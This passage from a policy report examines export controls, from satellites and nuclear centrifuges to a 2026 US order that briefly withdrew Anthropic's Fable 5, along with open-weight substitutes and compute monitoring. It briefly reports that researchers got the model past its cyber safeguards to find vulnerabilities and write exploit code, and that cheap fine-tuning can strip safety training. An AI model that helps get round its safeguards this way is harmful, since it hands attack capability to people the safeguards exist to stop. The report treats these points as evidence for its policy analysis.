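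Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, doubts that the controls caused most of the decline. Companies record a satellite's revenue in its launch year, often three or more years after the order. Most satellites launched between 1999 and 2001 were therefore ordered before Congress changed the rules, yet about half of the fall in revenue share had happened by 2001. The new rules could have delayed deliveries, but they cannot have deterred customers who had already signed. The telecommunications industry also crashed in those years. Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and another American company cancelled a large fleet.

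Hoffner puts the American share of revenue at 69% in 2013, higher than before 1999, while satellites were still on the Munitions List. William Reinsch, a former export control official, had said in Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) that the lost market share was permanent.

But the revenue figures include satellites that governments buy, so a few expensive American military satellites could raise the national share even if no foreign customers came back. The recovery shows that the controls did not ruin the industry, but they may still have been reducing its foreign sales.

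Estimates of the losses differ widely. The 2007 survey implies about $0.6 billion a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's later survey found losses of between $988 million and $2 billion over the four years from 2009 to 2012, or at most $0.5 billion a year. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group lobbying for looser rules, claimed losses of $21 billion for 1999 to 2009, or nearly $2 billion a year, in Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*. The survey figures are more credible, but they also come from companies with a reason to exaggerate, and a company cannot know how many sales it would have won without the controls.

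Hoffner reports that a State Department investigation found American parts in the most profitable ITAR-free satellite model, and that the parts' suppliers had neglected to get licences. The manufacturer, which had become Thales Alenia Space, had given up the whole line by 2013. A satellite manufacturer that wants to avoid American rules has to replace every American component, whereas an easily copied program needs no further supplies from its country of origin.

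American manufacturers rarely moved abroad in response to export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security received replies from 3,780 organisations, of which 514 reported some harm from the controls. Only 19 had relocated production or research abroad, and the bureau suggests that moving costs too much. More often, companies kept the factory at home and transferred the knowledge abroad. One very small company was licensing its thruster technology to European and Japanese manufacturers because it had so much difficulty selling to them. Another respondent said that licensing its technology would create future competitors but was keeping the company in business.

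In November 2014 the government moved commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's list, but Congress insisted on keeping the ban on sales to China. Even a foreign satellite with one minor American part still could not be sent there, so customers who wanted a Chinese launch had as much reason as before to avoid American parts.

Nobody has established how much the controls slowed China. China launched its first test navigation satellite in 2000. Hoffner argues that both China and Europe had many reasons to build a space industry regardless of US policy.

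### The Khan network

Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast, which pushes the heavier atoms outwards and leaves slightly more of the useful isotope near the centre. Thousands of centrifuges working together can produce reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, material for a bomb.

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan stole centrifuge designs while working in Europe in the 1970s and took them home. Pakistan's industry could not make many of the parts, so Khan bought them from foreign companies, taking advantage of weak European and Japanese export controls (The Dispatch, 2021). By 1984 Pakistan could reportedly build a bomb. China also contributed to this by supplying a weapon design, weapons-grade uranium and on-site technical help.

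Khan then sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through a network that the UN's nuclear inspectors traced to 12 countries, according to a confidential report described by Asharq Al-Awsat. Libya bought hundreds of centrifuges and ordered 10,000 more (Taipei Times, 2004). Each centrifuge has about a hundred parts, so the order called for roughly a million, which workshops in several countries were to make.

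Most of the central figures were prosperous Western businessmen rather than professional smugglers, as the Carnegie Endowment (2006) notes in its summary of an investigation by the journalist Steve Coll. They exploited gaps between national laws and the ambiguity of dual-use goods. A company could lawfully sell a precision tool or a metal tube and never learn where it ended up. Much of this trade was a grey market, although some sales clearly broke the law. By one early count, prosecutors in eight countries had charged only about 15 people, and sentences ranged from fines to seven years in prison.

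Governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinate their nuclear export rules, but Albright and Hinderstein (2005) found that the A. Q. Khan network had recruited suppliers even inside the group's member states. Shutting the network down did not recover what it had already sold. The Institute for Science and International Security warned that the network's centrifuge designs and know-how could survive the arrests, and that Iran and North Korea might need little more outside help.

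Libya is nevertheless evidence that a willing supplier isn't always enough. Its contacts with Khan's associates began in 1984, but when it gave up the programme in December 2003, it still had no working enrichment plant of any size. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, the nuclear engineer Scott Kemp blames Libya's political and bureaucratic institutions more than any lack of technology, but he also thinks technical obstacles can make such weaknesses worse. A badly run programme probably suffers most when parts arrive late, in the wrong order or without anyone to explain them.

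### Did supplier agreements slow the spread of weapons?

The United States and the Soviet Union began working together on the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975, a year after India's first nuclear test. The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) that this cooperation is a major reason so few countries have nuclear weapons.

She starts by arguing that sellers who fear losing a contract to a competitor offer lower prices and better equipment, and ask fewer questions about how it will be used. A buyer who can approach ten suppliers, and negotiates with four at a time, has 210 combinations of suppliers to choose from. With five suppliers there are only 5 combinations, and with one the buyer has no bargaining power.

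A cartel can prevent this competition by making every member follow the same rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group restricted sales of enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel. It let members keep selling reactors, but under stricter inspection. Buyers could still get nuclear power, but had much more trouble buying plants that could make bomb material.

Gheorghe counts seven countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014. South Africa gave up its weapons during the last period. The rate fell from roughly one country every four years to one every eight, and then to one in 24 years. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants also fell sharply after 1975, which supports her explanation of the decline.

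With only ten countries, other explanations are hard to rule out. The early group included the great powers, which had the strongest motives and the most scientists. Most other countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was also incomplete at first and not fully functional until the 1990s, so it may explain less of the slowdown before then.

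Kemp takes nearly the opposite view of technology controls. After studying 21 centrifuge programmes, he concluded that the technical barrier had gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing improved. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, and many of them, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. He thinks they held back because they valued their alliances and trade, and because nuclear weapons carried a stigma.

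Gheorghe sets aside the question of why countries want nuclear weapons, and most of Kemp's evidence concerns countries with capable engineers. Supplier agreements may therefore have done little to hold back Sweden but a good deal to hold back a country with less industry. *Beyond Nonproliferation*, by Ellis (2001), similarly concludes that traditional controls leave the trade in missiles and weapons from newer suppliers such as North Korea largely untouched, though they sometimes slow a programme or raise its cost.

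### Copies, parts and the number of suppliers

| Product | Form | Suppliers | Agreement among governments | Who found substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Mostly software | Hundreds of companies | Partial | Buyers, and some American developers |
| Commercial satellites | Hardware | A few large manufacturers | Very little | Buyers, and foreign manufacturers replacing American parts |
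| Uranium centrifuges | Hardware and designs | Few sellers of whole plants, many of parts | Strong after 1975, with gaps | States |

As with gun designs, a single leak of encryption code can supply everyone. Suppose 35 countries make an encryption program and agree not to release it, and each has a 95% chance of keeping to the agreement. If their decisions are independent, the chance that they all keep to it is 17% (0.95^35). With four countries, it is 81%.

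A single missing component can stop work on a centrifuge plant. If the plant needs ten specialised components and the buyer has a 90% chance of finding a willing seller for each, the chance of getting all ten is 35% (0.9^10). These figures are illustrative, but they help explain why Libya struggled to build a plant while anyone with an internet connection could obtain strong encryption.

Export controls can do little to restrict an AI model once its weights are public. But a few companies make the chips used for training, and the United States already controls their export.

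Economics as well as policy can limit the number of suppliers. *Market Power in Uranium Enrichment* described an industry dominated by four companies, partly because governments had restricted the technology and partly because large plants were cheaper to run. Centrifuges, which use a fraction of the electricity that earlier plants needed, then made much smaller plants competitive, so new companies could enter. Falling costs weakened control over enrichment, much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected them to in AI.

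Governments find it easier to agree on export controls when they all fear the same buyers. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted fewer nuclear states, and they cooperated on nuclear export controls even during the Cold War. But the United States was one of the few countries to treat commercial satellites as weapons, and its allies saw a chance to win customers. Gheorghe expects supplier agreements to weaken as power spreads among more countries, because more governments then have to agree and each has more reason to leave enforcement to the others. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) saw signs of strain in the nuclear trade, including new suppliers such as China and India and a growing role for brokers in countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

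## Open-weight models as a substitute for licensed ones

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. This is the closest any event has come to a direct test of what users do when a licence requirement removes a frontier model while cheap open-weight ones remain available. But the test was short, and a Chinese company launched a strong new model the day after the order, which makes the results harder to interpret.

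### Eighteen days without Fable 5

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released both on 9 June, offering Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block requests for help with cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report and acted on it.

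The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The programmer Willison (2026) reports, in a blog post with the same title as the statement, that his script greeted the model every minute and stopped getting replies at 9:59 pm. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

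The order did not stop Anthropic from serving Americans. However, R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people can sign up for a cloud service with little more than an email address and easily disguise their location. An American could also pass the model's answers on to anyone. As a result, the licence requirement, which covered only some users, became a ban on serving anyone.

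### When using a model counts as an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. A letter takes effect at once, whereas a new regulation normally requires public consultation, as Lawfare explains. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

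*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' capabilities give the second ground some factual basis, but calls its use against foreigners of every nationality unprecedented.

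The order applied to foreigners living in the United States because the "deemed exports" rule treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's home country.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that the rule covers people who only use a model. They send a question and receive an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. Under the department's 2016 guidance, potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

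Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on a huge number of its answers. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. But Mayer Brown notes that the department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that power now. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

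Export law is more lenient towards anything already public, and it exempts widely disseminated software. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have relied on this exemption for Fable 5. The exemption is an even better fit for a model that anyone can download for free. A developer that keeps its weights private and sells access may therefore be more exposed to export controls than one that gives the weights away.

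### The terms of the return

On 26 June the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it dropped the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious use of these two. The department reserved the right to reimpose the requirement. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, adds that the company promised to help develop standards for later models.

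Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and Opus 4.8 answers those instead. This is the kind of forgone feature that counts towards the licence burden, and it mostly affects ordinary programmers.

The order's security benefit may have been small. Anthropic reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if the result is right, foreign suppliers already offered the ability that had prompted the order.

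### Where the traffic went

OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, publishes its traffic figures. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an unsigned article, used them to compare companies' shares of the text passing through the service before and after the withdrawal. The GLM models in its table come from Zhipu, a Beijing company now called Z.ai.

| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June | Change, second week to fourth (points) |
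|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| Zhipu (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 10.6% | −2.6 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% | +1.6 |

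*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took Anthropic's customers, but the article needs careful handling because it gets some basic facts wrong. It dates the return of access to 3 July, two days after it happened. It also says the new model, GLM-5.2, was released on 16 June, one day after the ban. Zhipu began offering GLM-5.2 to its own subscribers on 13 June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. The model reached OpenRouter a few days later.

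The zeros for GLM are wrong too. The article's appendix shows an older model, GLM-5.1, handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or 441 billion a week, which is 1.8% of the 24 trillion total. The table evidently includes only GLM-5.2. With both models included, GLM still rose sharply, from between 1% and 2% of traffic to about 7% in two weeks.

Another problem is that the article must have left some traffic out of its total. The eight companies' shares add up to 99.8% in the first week, which leaves no room for GLM-5.1 or for companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, whose models OpenRouter also carries.

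According to OpenRouter's *Daily token totals for top 50 models*, its public data name only the 50 busiest models each day and combine the rest. Each company also counts tokens differently, so a token from Anthropic does not represent the same amount of text as one from Zhipu. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) warns that the figures exclude customers who buy directly from a developer and do not measure users or spending. Week-to-week changes in one company's share are therefore safer to use than comparisons between companies.

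The rankings support the claim that GLM's rise lasted. In mid-September, GLM 5.3 Flash was the fourth most used model on OpenRouter, and no Anthropic model was in the top ten. But GLM 5.3 Flash is a different and very cheap model, so we can infer little from its popularity about why people tried GLM-5.2 in June.

### How much of the shift the order caused

Anthropic's fall is smaller when measured from the week before Fable 5 came out. Its share was 19.1% then, so about half of the later 3.1-point drop reversed the gain from the launch. Its traffic grew from about 4.6 trillion tokens before the launch to about 5.6 trillion in the last week of June, because the whole service was growing.

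Between the second and fourth weeks, Anthropic lost 15% of its share, while MiniMax lost 28%, Tencent 20% and Google 16% without any order against them. A popular new model had arrived, and most of the established companies lost some of their share to it.

The daily figures also match the arrival of GLM-5.2 much better than the loss of Fable 5. Fable 5 became unavailable on the evening of Friday 12 June. GLM traffic fell over the weekend and was still below its usual level on Monday. It jumped on Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 appeared on OpenRouter, and by Wednesday it was nearly ten times the early June average. Oddly, much of the first surge went to the older GLM-5.1, perhaps because some software sent requests there until the new model was ready. Disappointed Fable users may have waited for something better than GLM-5.1, so the delay does not prove that the order had no effect.

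Few customers had much to lose, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and the error message Willison saw told users to switch to Opus 4.8. In a later post, Willison (2026) reproduced billing data from the payments company Ramp for July, after Fable 5 had returned. It made up only 8% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic's models, compared with 28% for Opus 4.8. Willison thinks the price put people off.

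GLM-5.2 cost $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, according to *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*. *Quantitative Analysis* puts this at a tenth of Fable 5's price. The saving on a finished task also depends on how many tokens a model uses. GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used 16,000, which offset much of its price advantage over that model.

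The launch and the order may have been partly connected. *GLM 5.2 Is Out* quotes Zhipu's announcement, which set the release for "5:21" and called it a special moment. Anthropic had received the order at that time the day before, and Zhipu may have been joking at its rival's expense. Zhipu cannot have trained the model in a day, but it could have brought the launch forward, and it got free publicity from news reports that mentioned the two events together. If Anthropic's whole loss of 3.1 points went to GLM because of the order, that would account for about half of GLM's gain, but the true share is probably much smaller.

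Chinese models were already doing well on OpenRouter before the order. The four other Chinese companies in the table had 67% of the traffic in the first week of June. Park's *Chinese AI models now capture up to 46%* (2026) reports that the Chinese share among American businesses using the service was 4.5% in the first half of 2025 and at least 30% in every week from 8 February 2026. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) put the share at about 60% in July, when Fable 5 was back.

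### How far open models trail closed ones

People who lost access to Fable 5 had closed alternatives that were better than GLM-5.2. On a widely used index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 scored 60 in June, Opus 4.8 scored 56, GPT-5.5 scored 55 and GLM-5.2 scored 51. The gap was wider on some practical work. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* (2026) rates models on producing business documents such as spreadsheets and memos, with Fable 5 at 1,587, Opus 4.8 at 1,356 and GLM-5.2 at 1,266. If these Elo ratings work as they do in chess, judges would prefer Fable 5's document to GLM-5.2's about 86% of the time, and Opus 4.8's to GLM-5.2's about 63% of the time.

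By mid-September, OpenRouter's copy of the Artificial Analysis index ranked Fable 5.1 first with a score of 53.4. The scale had evidently changed, since the original Fable 5 now scored 49.7. GLM-5.3 scored 44.9 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 43.8, so neither had caught up with the original Fable 5 in the 14 weeks since its release.

Qwen3.8 Max, a Chinese model from Alibaba, complicates the comparison. It shared first place with Fable 5.1, although another version scored only 45.4. Alibaba kept earlier Max models closed, but the technology investor Tunguz (2026) listed Qwen 3.8 in July among the summer's open releases. If Alibaba published the weights of the stronger version, there was no longer a gap on this index.

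Excluding that model, open models trailed by between three and seven months. The lower limit comes from the September scores. The upper limit comes from a prediction by Zhipu's founder, who is selling a rival product, that open models would match Fable 5 before the first quarter of 2027, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*. A licence that held a new model back for one month would use up between a seventh and a third of that lead.

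The best open models come from well-funded companies. Most of these companies are Chinese, including Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. The United States has Nvidia and Thinking Machines, which released a model with 975 billion parameters in July. Anyone may download Moonshot's Kimi K3, but it has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the file takes up 2.8 terabytes, and running it at a useful speed requires a rack of specialised chips, so few people can run it at home.

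### American companies and Chinese models

Businesses therefore tend to use the largest open models through a hosting company. WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* reports that many American startups pay hosts to run Chinese models so that their data stays in the United States. This puts a company subject to American law between the user and the model. A government that wanted to restrict the use of open models could start with the hosts, though it would miss smaller models that people run on their own machines. OpenRouter's figures also leave out these smaller models, as *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* points out.

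Estimates of how many American companies have switched depend heavily on the measure. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese models handled a record 58% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter by mid-July. But according to Ramp data in Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026), only 6.1% of businesses that spent money on AI that month paid for a platform serving open-source and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Both figures can be right, because OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, and a few heavy users of a cheap model can generate a huge number of tokens.

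Vercel, which hosts websites and runs a similar routing service, publishes data on spending as well as token use. Its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 29% of tokens in June, up from 11% in April, but accounted for less than 4% of spending. A token from a closed model therefore cost about ten times as much on average as one from an open-weight model. Anthropic received 61% of all spending that month, even though it had withdrawn its best model for most of the second half of the month.

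Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reports that the open-weight share rose in July to 36% of tokens and nearly 9% of spending. The largest shift was in personal assistants and other consumer products, where DeepSeek took business from Google. Customers with undemanding work seem to be leaving closed models first, while those willing to pay more mostly stay. The open-weight share of spending doubled in one month, which suggests that this pattern may be changing, but a single month is limited evidence.

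*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) covers a report of 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairs of two House committees. They found that both startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

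One proposal is to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. A contractor would then have to stop using a Chinese model or give up government business, while a food delivery company could keep using one. Better American open models might reduce dependence on China, but they would also give buyers another lawful substitute for licensed models.

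### Adapting a released model

Developers who start from open weights avoid most of the computation needed to train a model. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning takes as much compute per token as the original training, so the difference in total compute depends only on the number of tokens. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens and someone else adapts the model with 10 million, the adaptation takes one part in 1.5 million of the original compute. The European threshold for people who modify a model is a third of the original compute, or 500,000 times what this adaptation uses.

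Lowering the compute threshold would not solve the problem, because a threshold low enough to cover this adaptation would also cover student projects and thousands of small companies training a model on their product catalogues. Compute is a reasonable guide to which companies are building the most capable models, but a poor guide to what someone has done to a finished one.

Removing a model's safeguards is easier than creating its abilities. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to compromise a model's safety training for less than $0.20. Their approach also worked on an open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute has since found that existing methods for making open weights resistant to tampering are inadequate.

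Gomes concludes that restricting open weights would not solve the problem, because closed models have the same weakness. But when somebody exploits that weakness in a closed model, the developer can inspect the data they uploaded, watch how they use the adapted model and shut it down. It can also fix the weakness for every customer at once, as Anthropic did with its new classifier. A developer that has published its weights can do these things only for the copies on its own servers.

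People who adapt a model are still limited mainly by what its original developer built. They can make it better at a particular task or more likely to produce harmful output, but this does not give them a new frontier model. Adaptation is therefore a serious gap in a licensing regime aimed at misuse, but a much smaller one in a regime aimed at the dangers of developing ever more capable systems.

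### Gomes's open-weight paradox

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. Most countries have too little computing power to train a leading model, so open weights are one of their few ways to get advanced AI that they control. If a government restricts them without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to use AI through informal channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to suppliers outside Western rules. More AI use would then be impossible to audit.

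The argument applies only to restriction "without governed alternatives", so it is narrower than the title suggests. Gomes accepts that more people would follow the rules if a government combined restrictions with cheap, monitored access to good models. Some would still turn to unregulated channels, mainly those who already wanted to avoid supervision.

The evidence for displacement is weaker than the reasoning for it. Gomes cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, conducted between March and May 2025. In 69% of organisations, the leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that some employees break workplace bans, but the figure combines suspicion with evidence. It also counts organisations rather than people, so it could be high even if few employees broke the rule. In a company of 1,000 employees, if each had a one in 850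 chance of breaking the rule, there would be a 69% chance that at least one did.

The survey also concerns tools that an employer had banned but the law still allowed, and a "public" tool could be an ordinary chatbot from OpenAI or Google. An employee who pastes a work document into such a chatbot escapes the employer's supervision, but under a licensing regime the regulator would still oversee the chatbot's developer. The figure doesn't show how many people would have used the tools without a ban, so it cannot measure how much use the ban displaced.

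Gomes also points to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, which hosted more than two million public models by 2025. That number grew while releasing weights was lawful almost everywhere, so restrictions on release cannot have caused the growth. The number of models is better evidence that restrictions would be hard to enforce. DeepSeek built a strong model despite American limits on chip exports, but this does not show that the limits led it to build the model or made the model stronger. Gomes's most direct evidence of evasion is chip smuggling, which involves hardware rather than downloads.

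The June withdrawal adds little support for the theory. GLM-5.2 gained users while Fable 5 was unavailable, as Gomes would predict, but it was also cheap and new, and the older GLM models gained none in the first three days. Anthropic's behaviour fits the theory less well. It obeyed the order within five hours, negotiated, and accepted closer supervision to get its product back. Eighteen days would have been too short to move a laboratory abroad, so the episode is only weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a permanent rule.

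Gomes proposes instead to put the controls into the chips, which could record and report large training runs. One proposed rule would tie the most capable models to registered machines so that nobody could copy them without authorisation. Gomes presents this as a way to keep weights widely available, but a model that runs only on approved machines is not open in the usual sense, and the proposal looks much like licensing for models near the frontier.

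### Limiting supply at the source

Many of the two million models on Hugging Face are adaptations of models from a much smaller number of developers, so the total overstates how many suppliers a government would have to control. Only a company with Moonshot's resources could have trained Kimi K3, though thousands of people can fine-tune it. If a few governments agreed to require licenses for releasing the most capable weights, they could stop most of the supply by dealing with perhaps a dozen companies.

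Agreement is the difficult part because most of those companies are Chinese. The US government had already blacklisted Zhipu before GLM-5.2 came out, and the company reportedly trained the model entirely on Huawei chips. American rules could keep the model away from federal contractors but could not prevent its release. The Chinese government could, but it has little commercial reason to give up a strategy that is winning customers in the United States. Its draft export controls would also simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

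Laboratories that publish their models' weights may also depend partly on laboratories that don't. If Anthropic is right that foreign competitors distil its models, a licence that restricted access to a new frontier model would slow the development of the open models that followed it. Nobody outside the competing companies knows how much of their progress comes from distillation.

An agreement could not recall the copies that people already have. Those copies would matter less to most businesses each year, since a model that was three to seven months behind the frontier when releases stopped would soon be several years behind, and the licensed models would be worth paying for again. But the copies would remain useful to attackers, because a model that can find flaws in old software will still find them years later. It becomes less dangerous only as people repair the software.

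## Computing power as a limit on unlicensed development

Nobody can withdraw a released model, but training a new one from scratch requires hardware that a government can count. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) sets out the usual argument that more compute generally produces a more capable model, so frontier training takes place in huge, expensive data centres that are hard to hide. Regulators can also monitor the supply of chips, because very few companies can make them.

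Running a finished model takes far less equipment than training one. Nvidia's H100, which researchers use as a standard unit of AI computing power, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 35 of them can hold even Moonshot's 2.8-terabyte Kimi K3. A thousand people can also each run a copy in a different place without their machines communicating.

The chips used to train a model have to work together. Each chip processes part of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change, and then they combine their results before starting the next step. Developers normally keep the chips close together and link them with very fast connections, so a large training run tends to need a large building.

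### Chips and electricity for one training run

An H100 can in theory perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision commonly used for training. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. A well-run project might get 40% of the maximum, or 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip contributes roughly 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in that time. The number of chips needed for a 90-day run is therefore

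chips = training compute / (3.1 × 10^21).

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The table's figures are based on twice that power, to allow for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling, and on an assumed price of $30,000 per chip.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100-class chips | Power | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | $96 million |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | $960 million |
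| 10^27 | 320,000 | 450 MW | $9.6 billion |

Forty-five megawatts is about what 37,000 American homes use on average. A developer willing to take a year instead of 90 days could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP with about 8,000 chips drawing 11 megawatts. Newer chips also reduce the number needed. Nvidia's B200 is about as fast as 2.5 H100s, so 13,000 B200s could replace the 32,000 H100s in the table.

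*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that at the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and no known model with more than 10^26. Developers have almost certainly passed 10^26 since then, so a secret project of that size would no longer be at the frontier.

### What satellites can and cannot see

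Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, show how much outsiders can learn about a large site. Epoch AI, the research group they work with, bought satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia and counted the cooling units on and around its buildings. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the size and number of the cooling units indicate how much power the computers can draw.

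Four buildings had enough cooling for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Buildings in another part of the campus looked much the same but had few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that those buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. They also looked for signs of activity. One image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and another showed coloured "ghosts" on the fans, which meant the fans were turning.

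Cottier and Bye combined these images with estimates of Huawei's chip sales and concluded that three working buildings held chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, even though Huawei was not trying to hide the site.

The average building on the campus has about 72 megawatts of power, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP on Nvidia chips. A run of 10^25 would need about a sixteenth of that power. Huawei's chips need more electricity for the same work. If the four buildings are equally large, the three working ones have about 215 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.6 kilowatts for each one before cooling. A run of 10^26 on Huawei's chips would need about 85 megawatts.

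Satellites can therefore find most places where a training run of 10^26 FLOP could happen, but they cannot show what the chips are doing, which is the problem Koonin raised. A run of 10^25 FLOP could take place in a data centre too ordinary to attract attention.

The number of legitimate data centres makes a secret training run harder to find. Suppose analysts examine 1,000 large sites, one of which contains a secret run. Their method flags a secret run 90% of the time and wrongly flags a legitimate site 5% of the time. Their list would include about 50 legitimate sites and probably the one with the secret run. The analysts would need inspections, informants or records of who bought the chips to tell the sites apart.

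### Chips that reach China despite the controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. These restrictions provide more evidence than any other policy on whether a government can control where such chips go.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. According to CNAS (2025), these chips made up between 1% and 40% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a median estimate of 10%. These wide ranges come from a statistical model that extrapolates from known cases.

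Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate, over a longer period, of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025. The median is 660,000, or roughly a third of all China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations alone pointed to nearly 300,000, so the low end would be right only if prosecutors and reporters had already found almost everything.

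In a case the US Justice Department announced in December 2025, prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. They could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in less than two months, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about a year and a half.

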